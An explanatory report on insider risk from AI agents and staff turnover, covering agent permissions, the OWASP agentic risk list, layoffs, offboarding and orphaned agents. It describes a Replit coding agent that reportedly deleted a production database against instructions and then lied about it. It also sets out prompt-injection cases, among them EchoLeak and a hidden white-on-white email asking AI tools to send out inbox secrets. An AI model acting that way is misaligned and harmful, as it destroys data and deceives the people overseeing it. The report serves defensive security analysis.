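# Insider risk from AI agents during layoffs and staff turnover

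## What makes an AI agent an insider?

In computer security, an insider is a person or program whose legitimate access to an organisation's systems lets it do harm, on purpose or not. Until recently the word nearly always meant a person, such as an engineer who copies source code before joining a competitor or a clerk who emails the payroll file to the wrong address. Since about 2025, organisations have also been giving such access to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Many companies brought in agents during layoffs and reorganisation, when the people who understood the systems were leaving or unsure whether they would stay.

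Security writers began to treat agents less like applications and more like staff, mostly because an agent works out its next action from whatever it has just read. Plenty of older software also has wide access. A backup program, for example, reads every file a company owns, but it does the same thing every night, and few people would call it an insider.

### How an agent works

A chatbot answers and waits for the next question, whereas an agent can use outside apps on its own to complete a task for someone, according to Scientific American. Agents do this by working in a loop. They observe the current state, reason about their objective, select an action and use the result in their next decision, according to *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a survey of 66 studies by Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026).

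Suppose a clerk asks an agent to chase overdue invoices. Software around the model first assembles a long text, called the context, which contains the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request and a description of each tool the model may call. The model reads the context and writes a tool call, such as a search of the finance system for invoices more than thirty days late. Ordinary software runs the search, since the model cannot, and adds the results to the end of the context. The model then rereads the whole context and writes another call, perhaps to open the email thread with a customer. Later calls draft a reminder and send it. The loop stops when the model writes an answer instead of a call. Francis (2026), in *Can we manage the risks posed by AI agents?*, traces the design to *ReAct*, a 2022 academic paper that had language models alternate between written reasoning and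 actions.

A clerk's request and a customer's email both reach the model as text in its context, and nothing forces the model to treat the request as an order and the email only as information. Baek and colleagues describe how mistakes then carry forward. Hostile text alters the agent's reasoning, and the resulting decision changes a stored memory or calls a tool. The tool changes something in the outside world, and the agent later reads that change as part of its situation.

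### Where its power comes from

A model on its own has no rights in anyone's systems. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) represents an agent as a tuple, A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T is the tools, E is the environment in which the tools run, and P is the authority available to the agent. According to Goel, risk arises when P exceeds what the task requires and is exercised through T, particularly when untrusted text steers the agent. This condition does not include M's capability.

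P consists of ordinary things: accounts, credentials, connectors and memory. An agent may log in through an account in the company directory. It may hold a token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof that someone authorised the access, or an API key, a similar string that lets one program call another. Connectors are ready-made links to services such as email, file storage or a customer database. Memory is text that the agent keeps between sessions and reads in later ones, so something it saved in March can affect what it does in April.

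An agent with delegated access uses a particular person's permissions, usually through a token that the person granted. An agent identity is the agent's own account, with its own permissions, owner and log. JJ Milner, who runs the company that sponsored Francis's article, recalls that the early ChatGPT "had everything that you had, nothing more, nothing less", while newer designs treat agents as entities in their own right. Delegated access makes logs hard to interpret. *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, includes the question of whether a company can tell an agent's actions from its user's.

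Agents get much of their authority without anyone deciding to grant it. Goel uses the term "ambient authority" for the credentials and network access available where an agent's tools run. If a coding agent's workspace contains keys to the company's Amazon cloud account, the agent can open the company's storage while also reading files from strangers. Goel also describes an agent that runs in a sandbox, a restricted space for running software, but can trigger the company's deployment pipeline, which automatically tests new code and puts it live. Because the pipeline holds production credentials, the sandbox protects much less than it seems to. An assistant that runs on broad company credentials can also fetch documents for employees who aren't allowed to open them directly.

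Agents' permissions also grow. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a common sequence in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the work expands from finding problems to fixing them, the team adds more access than it intended and rarely revisits the decision. Okta, which sells identity software, points out that connecting one agent to several services removes the boundaries between them. A thief with a stolen sales login cannot touch payroll if it is in a different system, but an agent connected to both removes that protection. Employees accumulate access in much the same way, but agents quickly discover how much they have, while most employees, as Francis observes, never learn how much their profile permits.

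### Negligent, compromised or malicious

Security teams usually sort insiders by intent. A negligent insider makes a mistake or takes a shortcut. A compromised one has fallen for an outsider's trick or lost control of an account. A malicious one means to do harm. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* reports figures from the research firm Ponemon that attribute 53% of insider events to negligence or error, 20% to compromised or manipulated users and 27% to malice. These percentages don't show how many events a company should expect.

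Agents easily fit the negligent category. Rob Juncker, chief product officer of the security company Mimecast, described a firm that gave its marketing agents all of its customer data, sales records and internal communications, with no human oversight. The agents emailed customer data to the wrong clients and copied in competitors. The story comes from a vendor and the firm is unnamed, so it serves only as an illustration.

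For the compromised agent there is a better-documented case. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, send data out without the user clicking on the malicious content. The exploit goes by the name EchoLeak. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, class it as demonstrated rather than realised, because nobody documented harm to a customer. (Their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they declare.)

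The malicious category is the hardest to apply to AI agents. If an employee uses an agent to steal, the malice is the employee's. The usual example of malice in the agent itself comes from Replit, a platform on which people build software by giving instructions to an AI. In July 2025 a coding agent there reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) classifies the case under "rogue agents" and cites the Replit chief executive's remark that the agent "hid it and lied about it". Without that remark, the case is one of a program that invented a maintenance task and got it badly wrong, which would probably count as negligence in an employee. Sotiropoulos's own slides link this kind of apparent deception to hallucination, which gets worse under pressure to supply an answer.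 An agent needs only a broad goal and real access to do harm. A second Scientific American article, on tests in which some agents went beyond their instructions, notes that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage".

State of mind is a poor way to sort AI agents. Marshall Heilman, chief executive of the insider-risk software company DTEX, tried it in SecurityInfoWatch's *Why AI Is Becoming the Enterprise’s Most Dangerous Insider* (2026). He put hijacked agents under malicious misuse and agents that had obeyed planted text under compromised misuse, although these will often be the same agents. Sorting agents by where the harmful objective came from is more consistent. If an outsider supplied it, the agent is compromised. If nobody did, and the agent made a mistake while pursuing its task, the agent is negligent. "Malicious" would fit only an agent that formed the harmful aim itself.

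### Injection, hijacking, misuse and shadow deployment

Most of the vocabulary for agent risks now comes from the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) released in December 2025. OWASP is an online community under a nonprofit foundation, and many security programmes use its Top 10 lists as a baseline. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed to the list. The table follows the summary in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*; members of Microsoft's AI testing team helped review the list.

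| Code | Category | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goals or plans |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits delegated trust or inherited credentials |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, plugin or agent is compromised |
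| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or calls runs where it should not |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored material biases later decisions |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or intercepts messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents and systems |
| ASI09 | Human–agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent vouched for it |
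| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent drifts, or falls under outside control, and acts beyond its intended scope |

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch statement for the list, "These are not theoretical risks". They attached a named incident to six of the ten categories, including EchoLeak, a demonstration with no known victim. The list is useful for naming risks but not for judging how often they occur. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticizes the list for giving too little detail on how attacks appear and for being hard to turn into working controls.

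Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. It is not listed separately in the table because it comes first on OWASP's older list for language models, which defines it in terms of "crafty inputs, causing unintended actions". The injection is indirect when someone plants the text in a document, email or web page. Goal hijacking means replacing or altering an agent's objective. OWASP writes that "attackers manipulate an agent's natural-language input to affect and alter its intended goals". Tool misuse is the harmful use of a tool that the agent is permitted to use. In OWASP's words, "agents misuse legitimate tools using prompt manipulation or privilege control". Shadow deployment, which is not among the ten, is the use of an AI tool or agent without the approval or knowledge of the people responsible for security.

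An email that Mimecast received, which Juncker described to the same conference, helps distinguish these terms. Its author used white text on a white background to tell any AI tool reading it that the message was harmless, and to ask the tool to search the user's inbox for financial information or intellectual property and send it to an address. The hidden text is the prompt injection, a technique. If an assistant had obeyed, its objective would have changed from reading mail to collecting secrets, a result called goal hijacking. Sending the secrets through the mail function it was allowed to use would have been tool misuse, an action. If an employee had connected the assistant without telling anyone, the security team would not have known to monitor it, and all of this could have happened unnoticed.

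Tool misuse can happen without an attacker. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts commands such as "clean old items", which leaves the agent to decide what counts as old. An attacker exploits this vagueness in the example, but a colleague in a hurry could cause the same deletion by accident. Kumar and colleagues found 92 records in their registry that involved no adversary, and 87 of those had real consequences for somebody. People tend to publicise such failures only after they cause harm, so this proportion doesn't show how often an agent's mistakes do damage. The registry also confirms that the categories overlap, since the 451 records within OWASP's scope carry 964 category labels, a little over two each.

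### The Palo Alto Networks prediction

Much of the talk of agents as insiders traces back to *6 Predictions for the AI Economy*, written by the security company Palo Alto Networks as 2026 approached. One prediction, "The New Insider Threat: Securing the AI Agent", describes an agent that is always on, that people trust implicitly and that, if badly configured, has privileged access to critical systems. The company predicted that attackers "will no longer make humans their primary target" and that a single prompt injection would give them "an autonomous insider at their command", able to execute trades, delete backups or copy out the whole customer database. It also reported that machines and agents outnumber employees by 82 to 1, a ratio that covers machine identities in general.

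In the same prediction, Palo Alto Networks also forecast that companies will widely adopt a "non-negotiable" new category of AI governance tools, including an "AI firewall" that blocks prompt injections and tool misuse as they happen. The company sells such a product, so it stood to gain from the demand it forecast. Its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches the OWASP categories to features of its Prisma AIRS platform.

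That is a reason to treat its numbers and adjectives with care, but it does not make the idea wrong, and others had it at about the same time. Microsoft published *Beware of double agents* (2025) in early November of that year, and OWASP's definition of rogue agents describes them as "autonomous insider threats". Microsoft also has products to sell here. In November 2026 its Microsoft Security Blog announced new capabilities under the headline "Agents are your newest insiders". The boldest part of the Palo Alto Networks prediction is that attackers would turn from people to agents, and the public record cannot settle whether they have. Kumar and colleagues list 110 attacks or attempts involving agents seen in the wild up to early September 2026. This shows that such attacks are real, but a catalogue of agent incidents cannot show whether attackers have turned away from people.

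### New risk or inherited risk

Cosgrove (2026) states the main objection in the title *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*. Centric Consulting's *AI Agents Aren't Creating Security Problems, They're Revealing Them* explains why. Managers copy permissions from one employee to the next, people keep their old access when they change roles, and someone shares a folder "temporarily" and forgets it. For years none of this mattered much because nobody went looking. But an agent asked an innocent question will search everything it can reach and include the forgotten salary file in its summary. On this view, the agent has revealed an existing fault, and the remedy is the access review the company should have done anyway.

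Goel, who works at Microsoft, reaches a similar conclusion more carefully and supports it with a small experiment. Goel ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with five tools and no defences, through four scenarios ten times each. In 40% of runs, the agent used a powerful command-line tool when simple file access would have been enough. It followed instructions planted in files in 90% of runs. When secrets were in its environment, or when a pipeline script could send them out, the unsafe outcome occurred every time. These results are weak evidence of rates in real companies, because they come from ten runs per scenario of one model, now about a year old, in scenarios built to expose the fault. But they do show that excess authority and a plausible piece of text can cause harm without any software bug.

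The objection fits the Replit case well. A coding agent that can delete a production database during a freeze has access that the freeze should have removed, and the same would be true of a junior developer. EchoLeak is harder to explain this way. Copilot leaked data using the victim's own permissions, as Sotiropoulos notes, and the victim had every right to read that mail. An assistant has to read mail to summarise it, so even a company with perfectly tidy permissions would have been exposed. The weak point was that the assistant could take instructions from a stranger's email. Government agencies, which have no product to sell, also treat the risks as at least partly new. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued joint guidance with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom that lists autonomy and interconnectedness as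 sources of new risks, including accountability gaps.

Even people who consider insider risk from agents an old problem tend to agree that agents act faster than people. Archer, a vendor that regards agents as a permissions problem, calls speed the "genuinely new variable". A person acting outside their authority needs days or weeks to do serious damage, and a colleague or an auditor may notice during that time. An agent with the same permissions and no rate limit can finish before anyone checks the logs.

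An attacker who finds an exploit against an AI agent can reuse it against many companies. Okta argues that such an exploit "works every time", while phishing employees is slow and uncertain. That overstates its reliability, since language models vary from run to run and Goel's agent ignored the planted instructions in one run out of ten. But a success rate of nine in ten is close enough for an attacker who can send the same email to a thousand companies.

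Agents also obey text, and here the comparison with employees is most useful. People follow false orders too. TechTarget recounts how an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million to an attacker who used deepfake technology to pose as the chief financial officer. But that fraud required a convincing imitation of a particular executive and a victim with the power to pay, whereas the white-on-white email required only one paragraph and no knowledge of who would receive it. An employee who found that paragraph would most likely forward it to the security team, while an agent reads it in the same context that holds its real instructions.

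## Do layoffs and job insecurity make insider incidents more likely?

Layoffs plausibly make insider incidents more likely. Unlike an AI agent, an employee can lose a job, which can create a motive to harm the company, and slow paperwork can leave that person with a working login. The effect is hard to demonstrate or measure, because companies discover only some insider incidents and have little reason to publicise them.

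### How many people are losing their jobs

US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October and the highest November figure since 2022, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. From January to November, employers announced 692,510 cuts, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. More than half of that drop came from government, where announced cuts fell by 92%. Technology companies, where many staff can reach live systems and source code, announced 178,450 cuts, up 16%.

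Employers increasingly give AI as the reason for layoffs. By the end of November 2026, they had blamed it for 142,393 of the year's cuts, 160% more than a year earlier, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the Challenger figures. That is 21% of all cuts, compared with about 5% in 2025. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) notes that more employers outside technology were linking cuts to automation. But employers still blamed market and economic conditions for more of that month's cuts (a third) than AI (28%), according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

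These figures are weak evidence that AI caused the cuts. Challenger counts the reasons that employers announce, and nobody checks them, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Employers may well prefer to cite automation, which sounds like a strategy, rather than falling sales. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market research firm Lightcast, told the magazine that "we are not seeing" AI replace workers en masse in the labour data. The monthly pattern is also odd. Employers had attributed 112,713 cuts to AI by the end of July, which leaves fewer than 9,000 for August, September and October together, before the jump in November. Such large swings probably reflect a handful of large announcements. Some of those plans will also take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce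 by 20% to 30% by 2030.

For insider risk, though, whether staff believe AI caused a layoff may matter more than whether it did. Someone who hears that software will take over a colleague's work can feel insecure even if the real reason for the layoff was a bad quarter. The Challenger count also leaves out much of the workforce churn that security teams worry about. Churn includes resignations, reorganisations and role changes as well as layoffs, along with the uncertainty they cause among those who stay, so a company can have a lot of it without dismissing anyone.

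### Why incident counts don't settle the question

The largest body of evidence on insiders comes from CERT, the cybersecurity division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 incidents that the institute has collected since 2001. In each one, a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable, so the facts are better established than is usual in a field that relies heavily on surveys.

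It also limits what the collection can show about layoffs. The collection includes only people who were caught and taken to court, with no comparison group of employees who went through the same layoffs and did nothing. Suppose 30% of convicted data thieves had recently lost their jobs. That would be alarming if only 2% of all workers had recently lost theirs, but unremarkable if 30% had. Court records can show how an incident unfolded and what set it off, but not how much a layoff raises the odds. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge the wider difficulty, which they attribute to a lack of reliable data about people who might or might not commit an attack.

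The number of insider cases in a company's own records is "a bad metric of insider risk", according to an article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, because it mostly measures how good the company is at finding them. This is one of ten principles the article draws from Paul Martin's textbook *Insider Risk and Personnel Security* (2024). Layoffs are likely to make the metric worse. A company that starts watching departing staff more closely will find more theft among them even if they steal no more than before, while one that lays off half its security team will find less.

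A convincing study would compare companies before and after layoffs with similar companies that made none, and would check that all of them looked equally hard for insiders. Without such a study, it helps to separate the ways layoffs and turnover could do damage, because the evidence is much better for some than for others. Some people want revenge, some keep their access after they leave, some who stay hold on to data or privileges, and overloaded people make mistakes.

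### Grievance

Most people who lose their jobs don't harm their former employer, although the angry ex-employee is the most familiar kind of insider. Martin argues against the idea of the "rotten apple", a bad person hiding in an otherwise trustworthy workforce, and against the products that claim to find such people from their behaviour on the network. In Martin's model, insider behaviour develops when something in the person combines with outside pressure, a trigger event and an opportunity. Losing a job is an obvious trigger, and a company that is slow to close the person's accounts provides the opportunity on the same day.

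In 2016, CERT researchers studied whether the frequency of insider incidents was related to how engaged and connected people felt at work, and to perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe their employer values them and cares about their wellbeing. Gardner and colleagues report a negative correlation between perceived organisational support and insider misbehaviour.

The finding fits the idea that resentment causes incidents but doesn't prove it. Well-run companies may both treat people decently and secure their databases properly. A string of incidents could also lead managers to impose rules that make everyone feel distrusted. Perceived support differs from job security, since a company can lay people off with notice, honest reasons and decent severance pay, or keep everyone and treat them badly. If anything, the CERT result suggests that how a company handles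 a layoff matters alongside the layoff itself.

A more recent claim is that resentful or frightened employees sabotage their employers' AI projects. Deliberately corrupting an AI system's records would be an insider incident, but if a survey also counts refusing to use a new tool as sabotage, it is measuring reluctance, which harms no data. Human Resources Director mentions a fairly harmless case in which Amazon workers gamed an internal leaderboard of AI use. That distorts the company's statistics, but people often do this when an employer ranks them by activity, and it doesn't suggest that they would delete a database.

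### Access that outlasts the job

CERT defines an insider as someone who "has or had authorized access". The definition includes "had" because an account can keep working after a person loses the right to use it. The best-documented recent example involves twin brothers from Virginia, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter.

The Akhters worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. CyberScoop's *Twins with hacking history charged in insider data breach* identifies the company as Opexus, citing an earlier Bloomberg report. Both men had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015, and Muneeb was sentenced to 39 months in prison and Sohaib to 24. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the company discovered Sohaib's conviction and fired both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

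Prosecutors describe the next hour in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026). At about 4:50 p.m. the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account and cut off his VPN, the encrypted link to its network. Five minutes later he tried to get in and failed. Muneeb's connection still worked, and he told his brother so. At 4:56 Muneeb opened a government agency's database, blocked other users from connecting to it or changing it, and deleted it. Two minutes later he deleted a live database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, an average of one every 35 seconds. Many of them contained records of freedom of information requests and sensitive investigative files.

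The company's human resources department was recording the call on which its representative fired the brothers. The representative left within two minutes of firing them, but the brothers did not hang up, and the recording captured Sohaib asking, "Still connected? Still on the VPN?", according to Neowin's *Microsoft Teams becomes key witness in government database wipe crime*.

At 4:59, a minute after deleting the Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear system logs from SQL servers, the machines that ran the databases. At 5:44 he asked how to clear the event and application logs from Windows Server 2012. Prosecutors also wrote that the brothers used an AI tool when they didn't know the database commands they needed. The AI played a small part, although its use made headlines. It gave advice to a man who already had access and issued the commands himself, and a search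 engine could probably have answered the same questions. Nothing in the charges suggests that the tool had any access to the company's systems, so it was not an insider as an agent can be.

At 6:22 that evening, Muneeb began copying about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, from his company laptop to a USB drive. Prosecutors also accused him of stealing tax information on at least 450 people. Three days after the dismissal, someone working with the brothers wiped both of their company laptops by reinstalling the operating systems. The brothers returned the laptops only after that, according to the Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, its announcement of their arrest in December 2025.

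On 15 April 2026 Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day but backed out during the hearing, answering no when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). In that opinion, the judge allowed prosecutors to use the statement of facts that Sohaib had signed. On 7 May a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The court originally scheduled his sentencing for 9 September. The Justice Department's case page, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but does not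 identify which brother it is for.

The case is good evidence about lingering access because the two men lost their jobs in the same meeting and both wanted to harm the company, but the company happened to disable only one of their accounts. The man with the disabled account could not get in, while the other used his live account to delete 96 databases.

The twins' case is poor evidence that layoffs turn ordinary employees into saboteurs. The company dismissed them for cause, and both had convictions for similar crimes. They also began abusing their access before they had a motive for revenge. On 1 February, more than two weeks before the dismissal, Muneeb asked his brother for the password of a person who had filed a complaint through the EEOC's website. Sohaib looked it up in the database and gave it to him, and the Justice Department says it was then used to break into that person's email.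 Better screening might have prevented all of this, because the company learned of Sohaib's record only after he had worked there for almost eleven months.

The timings also suggest that people, like agents, can do serious damage within an hour. Muneeb took 56 minutes, and he needed only administrator rights and a set of databases that one person could delete alone.

### Data that people take and privileges that they keep

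People who leave may take data without feeling that they are stealing. Control Risks, a security consultancy, suggests that employees can feel entitled to data they created or worked on, particularly when they are changing jobs. That seems right as a description of how people feel. A salesperson who spent six years building a contact list may see it as hers, whatever her contract says. But Control Risks, which sells help with this problem, gives no figures on how many people act on the feeling.

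In a November 2026 lawsuit in New York state court, the members-only hospitality platform Dorsia alleges that a former senior engineer used a Claude account the company was paying for to plan his move to a rival startup, Rumor. According to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, Dorsia says he ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him. These are one side's claims. If they are true, the engineer chose to leave, so the case provides little evidence about layoffs. As in the Akhter case, the AI gave advice and the person acted, but by Dorsia's account the AI advised against taking the information.

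Both cases also suggest that planning misconduct with an AI assistant can be risky for the planner, because it leaves more evidence than a spoken conversation with a colleague would. Prosecutors could quote Muneeb's questions and cite the minute he asked them, and Dorsia could describe the chatbot's replies in its complaint.

The people who stay are harder to study. DTEX's *How AI Layoffs and Job Hugging Create Insider Risk* (2026) describes "job huggers", employees who cling to their roles after watching colleagues leave. The company, which sells insider-risk software, says they work longer hours, resist giving up access and hoard data to make themselves hard to replace. They also inherit departed colleagues' permissions, often without anyone deciding that they should.

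The more believable risk is that remaining staff inherit access. When a team of five shrinks to two, somebody still has to run the monthly billing job, and the quickest fix is to give one of the remaining two all the access the last person had. This can happen without anyone being anxious or planning harm. The same build-up of forgotten permissions makes agents dangerous, and a reorganisation speeds it up.

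The claim about hoarding is much weaker. DTEX gives no incident data, and it calls the behaviours it describes "mainstream" on the basis of a 2025 survey by the jobs site Monster, in which nearly half of US employees identified as job huggers. DTEX's own chief technology officer defines a job hugger as someone who clings to a role without being fully happy in it, which plenty of people do because they have a mortgage. The survey doesn't show that these people also refuse to hand over passwords or keep private copies of the customer database. Showing that would require evidence from access records.

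### Mistakes by overloaded staff

Mistakes get less attention than revenge but may matter more. After a layoff, the people who remain take over systems they don't know well, and the colleague who used to check their work may have gone. Control Risks says that staff under pressure may bypass controls or make avoidable errors. One of the 22 practices Gardner and colleagues recommend is to organize management and tasks in ways that reduce stress and mistakes. This is sensible advice from people who have studied many incidents, but a company can't use it to predict how many more errors to expect if it cuts a team by a fifth.

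A small increase in mistakes could still matter because they are so common. In the Ponemon figures, mistakes account for about twice as many insider events as malice does. If overwork made mistakes 10% more frequent, malicious events would have to rise by about 20% to add as many. This only illustrates the scale, since the figures come from a survey and nobody has shown that layoffs produce either increase. But it suggests that a company that prepares for a layoff only by watching for theft is ignoring mistakes, the more common source of insider events.

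Mistakes rarely end in a conviction, so CERT's court cases probably underrepresent them. An employee who emails a spreadsheet to the wrong client because she is also doing a laid-off colleague's job may get a warning, and her manager may never connect the error with the layoff.

### Removing access without making enemies

Companies can fix lingering access more directly than any of these other problems. They do this through offboarding, the process of removing a departing person's access and reassigning what they owned. Employers in the United States often shut off a worker's logins before telling them that they have lost their job, according to Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026). The Akhters' employer disabled Sohaib's account at about the moment it fired him, but left his brother's account active, even though he was in the same meeting.

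A mass layoff creates many chances for such a slip, because each person may have dozens of accounts and disabling the main login may not close them all. Many online services issue a refresh token, a stored credential that lets an app renew its access without asking for the password again. In some services, the token still works after the company disables the login. DTEX therefore recommends scheduling the removal of tokens and API keys for the moment of termination. It also tells companies to end file links shared with outsiders, stop trusting the person's own devices, and include contractors, whose accounts are often outside the human resources system. Automations and agents that the person ran need to be reassigned or shut down. DTEX has no data on how many incidents each step prevents, but most of the steps follow from how access works, and a company can check the result by trying a departed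 worker's old credentials.

Cutting off network access also doesn't protect files already stored on a laptop. When Muneeb copied the EEOC files, they were already on a laptop in his possession. A company that fires people remotely has to assume it has lost control of whatever is on their laptops, so it needs to limit what staff can store there.

Somebody will eventually miss an account, so it helps to have controls that work even when access isn't removed on time. Gardner and colleagues recommend secure backups and separation of duties, so that no one person can complete a dangerous action alone. If deleting a live database had required a second person's approval, Muneeb's forgotten account would have been far less useful to him. The same rule would protect the company from a tired administrator who deletes the wrong database by mistake.

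Human resources and security departments need each other's information. For example, security staff can see that someone downloaded 4,000 files, but they can't easily tell whether the person was stealing them or preparing a handover unless they know that the person is leaving or that a manager asked for a handover folder. Control Risks makes this point, and both it and DTEX recommend that the two departments plan layoffs together. At a minimum, security needs to know who is leaving or changing roles and exactly when, because people who change roles should lose their old permissions too.

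DTEX goes further and recommends that human resources tell security who is under pressure, so that security can watch for signs such as a rise in after-hours activity. This is harder to justify because, after a layoff, the people working late are often those who have taken over their former colleagues' work. A system that flags late hours will pick out the most overloaded staff, and if they find out, it may cause the resentment it was meant to detect.

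Martin recommends starting by helping people with whatever problems might be pushing them towards harmful behaviour, and says punishment at the first sign of trouble is rarely the right answer. CERT's correlation between support and misbehaviour is consistent with this advice, but it doesn't show how many incidents more support would prevent.

Fair treatment can conflict with quick removal of access. Someone who learns from a failed login that they've been laid off after ten years has good reason to be angry, and colleagues who hear about it still have their own access. A company can reduce the conflict by first removing the most dangerous permissions, such as deleting databases or exporting customer records in bulk, and then telling the person face to face while their email still works. This may suit most people in an ordinary layoff, but it wouldn't be safe for someone fired for hacking.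 For those who stay, Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, suggests short surveys asking employees how connected they feel to the company. He told Human Resources Director that their answers are more reliable than anything an employer can infer from their email and Slack messages.

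## What happens to an agent when the person responsible for it leaves?

An agent is orphaned if it still runs or holds credentials after the person responsible for it has left or moved to another job. It can keep working long afterwards, usually without anyone having decided that it should. For example, an analyst might build an agent to save herself a few hours a week, and her colleagues come to rely on its reports. When she resigns, the offboarding checklist covers her laptop, badge and login, but not the agent.

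Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* calls such cases "dead code, live cred", meaning abandoned software whose credentials still work. But people may still depend on an orphaned agent's work, which makes it harder to deal with. A change of role can also orphan an agent, and people are less likely to notice. If the analyst moves to marketing, her account stays open, and an agent that uses it can keep reading finance data until someone removes her old permissions.

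### Delegated access and agent identity

Goel notes that an agent with delegated access can't open anything that the analyst herself can't. Closing her account should eventually stop the agent, possibly while the business still needs it. If the agent has its own identity, it keeps working after she leaves, which is one reason to set it up that way. The company can also cut it off without affecting anyone else's access, but somebody has to remember that it exists. Otherwise, it may keep running with nobody watching it.

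The two arrangements also fall under different rules. In Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and logins, a company can write access policies for agent identities. When an agent acts on a user's behalf, Entra applies the user's policies instead, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a running log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

Many companies use both arrangements, along with shared service accounts, which are logins that several programs or people use and that belong to nobody in particular. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Agents worked under a human user's identity in 31% of their organisations, had a dedicated identity in 36%, and used a shared service account in 43%. Another 12% of respondents didn't know what their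 agents used, so they would struggle to predict how a departure would affect those agents.

Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The answers suggest that a single company often runs agents in several ways at once, though a few hundred online respondents can't represent all companies.

### An account disabled at 17:00

This example is hypothetical, but its timings come from current platform documentation. An analyst has an agent that compiles a weekly sales report. It reads a web dashboard through her login session, sends email with a delegated token, queries a database with a key she created, and saves the report to a team folder through a shared service account. On her last day, an administrator disables her Entra account at 17:00.

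The delegated token is the easiest to predict. Microsoft sets its access tokens to last one hour by default, so a token issued at 16:59 works until 17:59. The agent also holds a refresh token, which lasts 90 days by default in most cases. That won't help it, because Entra checks the account at every renewal and will refuse a disabled one. (If the analyst had only changed jobs, her account would have passed the check, and the agent could have gone on renewing its access.)

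Email may stop sooner. Microsoft's main email, file and chat services support continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies a service directly that someone has lost access. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes, which would mean 17:15. The software requesting access must support this too, and a home-made agent may not. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) says that access tokens cannot be revoked and only expire, which is the safer assumption for such an agent. Within Microsoft's own Power Platform, the suite in which office staff build many of their own automations, only the Dataverse data store supports continuous access evaluation.

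The end of the login session is harder to predict. The dashboard issued its own session token when the analyst logged in, and Entra cannot revoke it. The session lasts until the token expires, unless the dashboard first receives notice that her account is disabled. Microsoft says its automatic updates to connected applications typically run every 20 to 40 minutes, so a dashboard that receives them might shut her out by about 17:40. A dashboard that doesn't receive them may never check with Entra during the session, which could last hours or weeks depending on the dashboard's settings.

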